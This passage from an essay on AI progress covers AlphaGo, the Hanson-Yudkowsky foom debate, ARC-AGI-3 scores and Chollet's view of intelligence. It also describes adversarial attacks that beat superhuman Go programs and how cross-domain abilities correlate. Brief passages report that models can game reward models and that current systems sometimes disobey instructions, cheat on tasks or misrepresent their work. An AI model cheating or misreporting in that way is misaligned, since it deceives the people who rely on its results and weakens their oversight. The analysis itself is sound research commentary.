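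Slow progress through the range of human skill can still include a jump near the end. By DeepMind's rough conversion of 230 Elo points to one amateur rank, AlphaGo's 1,200-point lead over Crazy Stone in October 2015 equaled about five ranks. Go programs usually gained one rank a year, so this was a jump of about five years' progress, half of what AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

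If progress had slowed to half a rank a year, the same lead would equal ten years of progress and barely qualify as a sudden jump. With one GPU, AlphaGo led by about one rank, or one to two years of progress. All these figures are uncertain, partly because the top Go ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from only the rules and random play. DeepMind also merged the policy and value networks into one (World Economic Forum, 2017) and removed the quickly simulated games and the Go-specific features that researchers had designed by hand.

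When Zero played against itself, its tree search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to choose the better move directly and to predict who would win. The improved network then made the search stronger, and the process repeated.

Its rating rose steeply at first and then flattened. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. No finite Elo gap gives an expected score of 100%, but a hundred straight wins suggest a lead of at least 600 points. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached the highest rating.

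| Program | Date | DeepMind's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | about 1,930 |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie | May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 |

These ratings may overstate the later gains, because they come largely from games between versions of AlphaGo. They still show that Zero was not a jump in strength over the program before it. AlphaGo gained about 90 points a month between October 2015 and May 2017, while Zero added 327 points in five months, or about 65 a month. A stronger program already existed throughout Zero's first 36 hours of training, when its rating rose steeply.

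Zero did, however, get much more strength from its hardware than earlier programs had. It played on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48 across many machines. Brundage's hardware argument therefore cannot explain why Zero was stronger.

Fortune reported that training AlphaGo Zero took only days, compared with months for the earlier AlphaGo. But the training required enormous computing power. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* finds that it used 300,000 times as much as training AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

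In Go, the strength of the best program jumped in October 2015, probably by about five years' worth of progress. Strength for a given amount of hardware seems to have risen much less at first, then sharply with AlphaGo Zero. Within two years, the best program went from needing a large database of human games to needing none, a change that Elo ratings don't measure.

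## Can a superhuman game player mark a turning point?

AlphaGo's jump of about five years was limited to Go, so it matters to the Singularity only if a machine that beats everyone at one game is a sign that general AI is near or will come suddenly. Many AI researchers once believed something like this about chess.

### Chess and the core of the intellect

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The idea was reasonable. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, but nobody can calculate to the end of a game, so people have to plan, judge positions and learn from their losses. Those abilities are useful almost everywhere. The same year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion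 within ten years, but it took 39.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explicitly linked superhuman chess to general AI. He guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

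These arguments assumed that a machine would have to play chess roughly as people do. A person can examine only a few positions a second, so a strong human player needs good judgement about which ones to examine. Deep Blue examined so many that it could win with much cruder judgement. It could only play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue beat Kasparov in one game. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised it didn't.

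Hofstadter guessed that a champion chess program would also be good at other things, and Deep Blue wasn't. AI researchers often complain that critics decide a task never needed intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, but that complaint doesn't apply well here, because anyone could check Hofstadter's guess. Winning a game is evidence of general intelligence only if a machine without it would be unlikely to win.

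A weaker inference was still possible after Deep Blue. Even if a winning program is narrow, we might learn from how its builders made it how AI improves and how far one team can get ahead of the others.

### One deep insight or thousands of small ones

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single project could leap ahead of the rest of the world after a few deep insights. Hanson thought progress would come from many small pieces spread across many companies, so the world would speed up more or less together.

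Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He then asked what it would take to convince readers that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working, and named the engineer Douglas Engelbart as the person he knew who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of the linked text later used on the web to a thousand computer professionals. The team used its own tools to build more tools, much as UberTool would.

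Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. He argues that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, and that no small team can supply them all.

Yudkowsky replies by pointing to how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He calls this recursivity, and he thinks it explains why human brains took over the world while Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer a little quicker without changing the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design has improved the designer. His favourite precedent is the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a change in brain architecture seems to have mattered a great deal. Hanson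 answers that this was a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate culture.

How far one laboratory can get ahead depends heavily on how much a typical insight improves an AI. If each insight improves it by 0.5%, a laboratory that finds 50 more of them than its rivals is 28% ahead. If a single insight improves it tenfold, whoever finds it first is ten times ahead until somebody copies it. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of this. Hanson listed such "lumpy" designs among the things that widen the gap between competitors, along with unequal resources and early wins that make later ones easier. Leaks of information and shared technical standards narrow the gap. He thought leaks had become much more common over history, and that this was why farming and industry spread to many groups instead of making one supreme.

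### The argument over AlphaGo

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, claimed that everything about AlphaGo fitted his side of the debate with Hanson. He argued that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else, and that DeepMind had bought no parts from the companies that sold Go programs and had used little of the detailed work in the best open-source ones. He added that an earlier DeepMind system had learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without being adjusted for each game. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had said in 2008 that AI companies would start to trade parts once the technology improved, but it had improved and they still weren't doing so.

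Yudkowsky also argued that AI passes quickly through human level on its way from far below it to far above it. He joked that AlphaGo had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". Then Lee Sedol won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss partly invalidated his post. The period in which a machine is mostly superhuman but a person can still sometimes beat it might be longer than he had thought. In chess that period lasted roughly nine years, if we count from Deep Blue's match to the first program with a higher rating than Kasparov.

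AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case in 2017, because it learned without any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he argues that the program was simpler than its predecessors yet better, so architecture mattered more than Hanson had allowed. He adds that it improved by doing without centuries of human knowledge about Go, although accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent sudden gains, and that one laboratory was well ahead of the field.

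He didn't claim that AlphaGo Zero was a general AI or that it had improved itself in the way he had feared, but he thought this made the result more worrying. If researchers could take Go programs from losing to professionals to being far beyond them in two years, just by finding a better and simpler design, then very fast gains don't require an AI that redesigns itself. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

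Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that are superhuman at something. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard way to fit a line to data, beats human judgement at many predictions. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, where the details matter more than the architecture. He saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed, or close to the last.

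Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky was measuring the wrong thing. He accepted that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than ours, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. A program that beats all other Go programs has outgrown the rest of the world at only one task.

The reply is right about Go but somewhat weaker as a general argument. AlphaGo Zero's method needed less knowledge of Go than earlier methods and worked better. That is at least weak evidence that a general method can replace many specialised parts. If this kept happening on increasingly broad tasks, Hanson's position would become hard to defend.

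### Whose prediction fared better?

DeepMind had a real but short lead in Go. It published its method, and in May 2018, seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released an open-source program that used it. The program won all twenty of its games against top professionals. Hanson had described this kind of leak. But DeepMind gave its method away, and a company whose AI was improving itself might not, so the short lead in Go is weak evidence of how long a lead would last when much more was at stake.

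Hanson wrote in 2017 that the best evidence would come from broad AI systems, once people had built some. Today's leading models are much broader than anything that existed then. Each is mostly one large neural network, usually a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A company trains the network to predict the next piece of text, then trains it further by rewarding good answers. Nobody assembles it from separate modules for chemistry, law and poetry. Yudkowsky came much closer to predicting this than Hanson did. Hanson's 2008 post "I Heart Cyc" was named after a project whose staff entered common knowledge into a database by hand, an approach that produced nothing comparable.

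Accumulated human knowledge mattered a great deal, though. AlphaGo Zero got better without human games, whereas language models learn most of what they know from trillions of words that people wrote. Hanson was right that a broad system needs an enormous amount of detail, but wrong about how AI would get it, because one general method absorbed the detail in months. Yudkowsky had seen this possibility in 2017, when he wrote that the last argument against expecting rapid gains would be the assumption that AI cannot quickly take in what humans learned over centuries, and told readers to watch for signs that it was false. Language models are such a sign, at least for knowledge that people have already written down. They are weaker evidence that AI can quickly learn facts nobody has discovered yet, which may need slow experiments.

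However, no single insight has given one company a lasting lead in language models. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Engineers across the industry have since made many improvements to chips, data and training methods, which spread through papers, open-source code and people who change jobs. This looks more like the kind of progress Hanson expected, though his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks much too long.

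Yudkowsky more accurately predicted what the systems would look like, and Hanson, so far, how evenly progress would spread. Their main question is still open because people still direct the research that improves AI. If an AI took over that work, the lead that now lasts months might grow instead of shrinking.

### What carried over from the game programs

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting with only the rules of each game. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook a leading shogi program after 2 hours of training, the chess program Stockfish after 4, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after 30. These times are a little misleading because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating practice games in parallel.

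AlphaZero then played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Its score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, or one year of progress at the usual rate for chess programs. The method had broken the trend in Go but barely changed it in chess, where decades of small improvements by programmers had left less to gain. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to their program.

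AlphaZero was one method but three players. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

All these programs needed the rules to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, instead learned a model of each game from experience. The model predicted the next reward, the best moves and the likely result, and MuZero searched it to choose its moves. The program matched AlphaZero's strength at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games. This was a step toward real-world problems, where a program isn't given the rules. But in the main Atari test MuZero trained on about 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. DeepMind later used MuZero to help compress YouTube videos and reported data savings of about 4%.

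The most important method to carry over was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and its training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained this way on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. This training included no worked solutions. R1-Zero's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%, and it learned by itself to spend longer on harder problems.

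This resembles AlphaGo Zero, with a correct answer in place of a won game. But R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text, rather than from scratch. DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's tree search but could not get it to work well, partly because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. DeepMind had more success with search in AlphaProof, which looks for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

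AlphaGo therefore came before something important, though not in the way Newell or Hofstadter would have expected. Its skill at Go did not transfer to other subjects, but its training method did, mainly to those where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

Deep Blue and AlphaZero could prepare extensively for one game. A better test of general ability would make the same system play several games it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced such a test in March 2026. François Chollet, whose objections to the intelligence explosion came up earlier, co-founded ARC Prize.

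The benchmark has 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. In one game, the player crosses a maze with guards and moving patrols. An AI sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

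ARC Prize advertises that humans can solve 100% of the games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people beat each game on their first and only attempt, not that everyone could. Most games had many more winners, and ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that proved too hard.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a person. The Decoder gives the formula for each level as (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 100%. An AI scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the person, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

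At launch, no leading model reached 1%. The best scores then rose as follows, with every model playing unpublished ARC Prize games in the same standard set-up.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

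The March figure comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Progress was not steady in between. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that newer models from both companies still scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

### Two harnesses and two scores

ARC Prize uses two harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and pass its moves back. Astra's second score, from the other harness, is 99.9%.

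The Standard harness is the same for every company. It discards the model's private reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its company built for it. With this harness, Astra's private reasoning carries over from one move to the next, and when the session grows too long, a process called compaction condenses the older part.

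OpenAI had pressed for this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said it was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. With both memory features on, Sol scored 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Sol's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. But 38.3% is almost five times Sol's official score and about three times the 13.3% it had scored on the public games, so the tripling in OpenAI's title probably refers to the public games. Those are apparently easier, so Sol may not have beaten Opus 5 on equal terms.

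Chollet accepted the general point. He rules out software designed for the benchmark, but he considers it fair to use general settings available to any customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
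| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning hardly matters with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Memory therefore seems to have been Astra's main problem in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

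People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with them. Only the 62.7% score is suitable for comparing Astra with the models of March. TNW reports that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses and makes the gain look larger than it was.

### How much of a jump was it?

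ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, which is fast. But the benchmark was new, so there was no established trend to compare the jump with, and nobody can say how many years of earlier progress it equals.

The squared formula can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an AI finishes every level, starts by using five times as many actions as a person, and halves that number every two months. Its score goes from 4% to 16%, then 64%, then 100%, all within six months. This effect probably explains only part of the actual rise, because the early models failed to finish most levels. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games wastefully at first and become efficient later. Understanding a game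 seems closer to all or nothing, so a small gain in reasoning or memory might be enough for a model to understand many more games at once.

Older models may also have been closer to success than their scores suggested. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. They report 99% on the public games with two Claude models released before Opus 5. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the method allowed a second attempt with a stronger model on any game that scored below 80. Success on public games can also be misleading. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Still, if Schema works as reported, part of what changed by September was that models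 no longer needed such help.

Companies may also have trained their models for this type of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits better reasoning instead, and both explanations could be true.

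### Is it AGI?

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure further progress. The company highlighted the 99.9% score in its announcement (EconoTimes, 2026). But OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and it published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

ARC Prize congratulated OpenAI but declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards.

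The results don't show that Astra is superhuman at these games either. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median is based on members of the public who completed the level, whom ARC Prize had not chosen for puzzle skill. When the benchmark launched, the human standard was the second-best of ten players, which is harder to beat.

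Even so, Astra is closer to the program that Hofstadter imagined than Deep Blue was. It learned the rules of each game while playing, and it can also talk about poetry. Its mastery of these games is evidence of broader ability because it is a general-purpose model. If a narrow machine had mastered them, we would have learned as little about general AI as we did from Deep Blue.

Other companies followed quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% on 13 October, six weeks after Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. The list doesn't give a harness for each score, but Astra's entry of 99.95% matches its result with the adapter, so these scores are probably not comparable with 62.7%. Several other companies scored far lower, with xAI's best model at 10% and DeepSeek's at 6%. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky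 quite predicted this split between a small leading group, whose members were weeks apart, and a larger group far behind.

GPT-6.2 also shows that a model can play unfamiliar games perfectly and still need someone to check its other work. On a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, its stronger version, Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The measure is strict, since a model that was right 91% of the time on every question would score about the same. But an analyst who got one figure in eleven wrong would still need someone to check the work.

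## Why might superhuman skill in one domain not spread to others?

GPT-6.2 scored perfectly on unfamiliar games but was still unreliable with spreadsheets. If skill spread easily between domains, the first superhuman result in an important domain would be a sign that superhuman AI in general was close. Critics give several reasons to doubt that it does, and some have held up better than others.

### The first-step fallacy

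The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people tend to commit a "first-step fallacy" when a machine does something impressive, by calling it a first step toward general AI. He took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In his view, people who make this mistake assume that all work on AI lies along one line ending in human-level intelligence, so any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress toward landing on the Moon. Climbing taller trees would bring the monkey closer to the Moon, but could never get it there.

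Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle AI researchers kept running into. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived his argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She gives three examples of systems that people had called a first step or a step toward general intelligence: Deep Blue, IBM's Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She adds that test names also mislead people. Researchers name a test after a broad ability such as reading comprehension, and journalists then report that computers read better than humans. But the test covers only a narrow version of that ability, and a model can often pass using statistical shortcuts.

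Of Mitchell's examples, Deep Blue and Watson never developed into anything general. But GPT-3 was an early model in the line that led to GPT-6 Astra, so it now seems fair to call it a "step toward general intelligence."

Dreyfus was still right that an impressive result alone doesn't show whether a method leads any further. A better sign is whether the same method, given more data and computing power, improves at tasks its builders never designed it for. A faster Deep Blue would only have played better chess, while larger GPT models got better at most things people write about.

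### Buying skill with experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains how a system can have great skill and little intelligence. Skill at a task depends partly on built-in knowledge and past experience. With unlimited amounts of either, engineers can make a system as skilled at that task as they like. In the extreme case, a program that stores the answer to every question in an exam gets full marks and can do nothing else.

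Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, the amount of experience it needed, the range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from those it has already encountered.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can become highly skilled without learning efficiently. It played about 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000. AlphaGo Zero became a much stronger player than a professional, but it used more than thirty times as many games. The comparison is rough, because professionals also learn from teachers and from centuries of recorded games.

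Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC, the ancestor of ARC-AGI-3, to measure this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Leading models did poorly on the puzzles for several years. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models now score close to the maximum on the original set, and examines whether a model that solves a puzzle can also reuse its rule on closely related tasks.

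*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate concern that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Accuracy also leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

One reply to Chollet is that if a company can afford to train its AI to superhuman skill in one field after another, the effects on the world may be much the same as if the AI had learned efficiently. The company also pays for the training only once, because every copy of the system has the skill. The reply fails for tasks that lack enough examples to train on, such as running a company on Mars or building a superintelligence.

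### Rules, simulation and scoring

Go is an easy domain for an AI to become skilled in because its rules are exact, its games take little compute to simulate, and its scoring is certain. Few kinds of work have all three features.

| Domain | Exact rules? | Cheap simulation? | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Certain, at the end of each game |
| Theorem proving | Yes, in a formal language | Not needed, as a computer can check the proof itself | Certain and usually fast, but only for finished proofs |
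| Software | Yes for the programming language, no for what users want | Usually, as programs can run in isolation | Fast, but tests miss some faults |
| Biology | Only partly known | For some problems, such as the shapes of proteins | Days to years, with noisy results |
| Management | Few | No | Months to years, with a lot of luck involved |

Suppose an AI needs a million attempts to master a task. A thousand computers can finish in about 17 minutes if each attempt takes a second, but a thousand laboratories need 19 years if each attempt is an experiment that takes a week.

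Noisy results also make it harder to learn what works in some domains. Suppose a better way of managing companies raises the chance of a profitable year from 50% to 55%. A researcher would have to follow roughly 1,600 companies under each method for a year to detect the difference reliably. A Go program can play that many games in an afternoon.

Chan and colleagues see the same divide in recent AI progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts, but progress in biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Even in mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

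However, training doesn't always need an exact score. Companies also use reward models, which learn from human preferences to judge how good an answer is. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a small language model, using 5,000 prompts for each. One copy trained on competition mathematics and received a reward only for correct answers. The other trained on open-ended conversation, and a reward model that never saw a correct answer scored its replies.

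The two copies of the model, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation, improved almost equally at mathematics. On a standard set of 500 problems, the original model scored 71.6%, the mathematics copy 79.8% and the conversation copy 79.2%. In a conversation test, where another AI picked the better of two replies, the original model won 4% of the time, the mathematics copy 30% and the conversation copy 61%. Training with a learned judge can therefore produce large gains on tasks that have no exact score.

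A reward model trained on human preferences may be less useful for going beyond human ability. The rules of Go identify the winner correctly even when both players are better than any human, but a reward model may fail to recognise a good business strategy that no person would have thought of. A system might also learn to get high scores from the reward model without doing better work. Reward models could therefore help AI become competent in many messy domains long before it became superhuman in them.

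### Superhuman with bugs

During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who thought AlphaGo had made a bad move should assume they had misjudged it. He compared looking for its mistakes to looking for exploitable patterns in share prices with the naked eye. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he concluded that some of its odd moves had simply been bad.

He described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs" and used the term "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which people can still find and exploit such a machine's flaws.

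Superhuman Go programs can still lose to opponents trained specifically to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's inner workings.

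A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without tree search, after training with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

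They trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it found a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Searching more positions helps KataGo, but less than one might expect:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
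| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already far better than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

The adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, but it is not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Elo ratings cannot describe this situation, because that win rate implies a lead of about 600 points over KataGo, which beats professionals, who in turn beat amateurs.

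People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

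KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary lost all 50 games against one of the resulting versions. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that version, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They first attacked the May 2024 version of KataGo, which had been trained on ring positions for well over a year. A new adversary won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They then trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, with each side learning to beat the other's latest version. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games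 against the resulting defender when it searched 512 positions per move. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, which was also vulnerable to the ring trick.

Most of these attacks were variations on the ring, and people found the variations no harder to defend against than the original. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions of this kind.

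KataGo's skill therefore did not spread even to some unusual positions in the one game it plays. But it still beats the best humans at normal Go, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these flaws before them, although players had used the program since 2019. Hidden weaknesses matter more in computer security, where opponents search for them, than in work such as protein design. Weaknesses in an automatic judge could also matter when an AI trains against it, since the training rewards anything that fools the judge.

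### Near-perfect at mathematics, unreliable at debugging

The broadest models have uneven abilities too. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems on which the best score was then about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

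The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but this makes little difference to the size of the gain. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a 5% score on the full set would be about 9% on the rest.

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their own work.

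One familiar explanation for such unevenness is Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, while abstract reasoning is recent. His explanation applies better to robots than to debugging, which is abstract work done on a computer. The difference in scoring probably explains more. A FrontierMath problem is complete as written and has a definite answer, whereas someone looking for a fault in an AI experiment has to decide what to check, and each check can take hours.

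A weakness in one generation of models may also disappear in the next. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that charades required acting, language and social skills far beyond any AI. Today's models are much better at language, at least.

Uneven progress could even make general AI arrive more abruptly. If a job needs both mathematics and debugging, an AI that is superhuman at mathematics and poor at debugging cannot do it alone. Once its debugging improves enough, it may almost immediately do the whole job better than people.

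### One model, many domains

The main evidence that superhuman skill in one domain might spread to others is that the same few models now lead in mathematics, programming, science and much else. Their skills in these domains also tend to rise together.

Researchers measure whether skill in one domain goes with skill in others by comparing how the same models rank on different tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 tests. It is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

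Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model versions on twelve tests, four of which imitate paid professional work. All the tests were positively correlated, at 0.79 on average. A model's average score on the other tests predicted 77% of the variation in its results on the professional ones. A single underlying factor, something like general ability, explained 79% of the variation in all the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten tests, but its scores come from the same company's leaderboard as Zhu's, so it is not an independent check. In tests of human intelligence, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

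The pattern even extends to tests of how well models understand the physical world. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) finds that twelve such tests together rank models almost exactly as general tests do. But scores on two of them, one on spatial reasoning from video and one on comparing several images, were almost uncorrelated.

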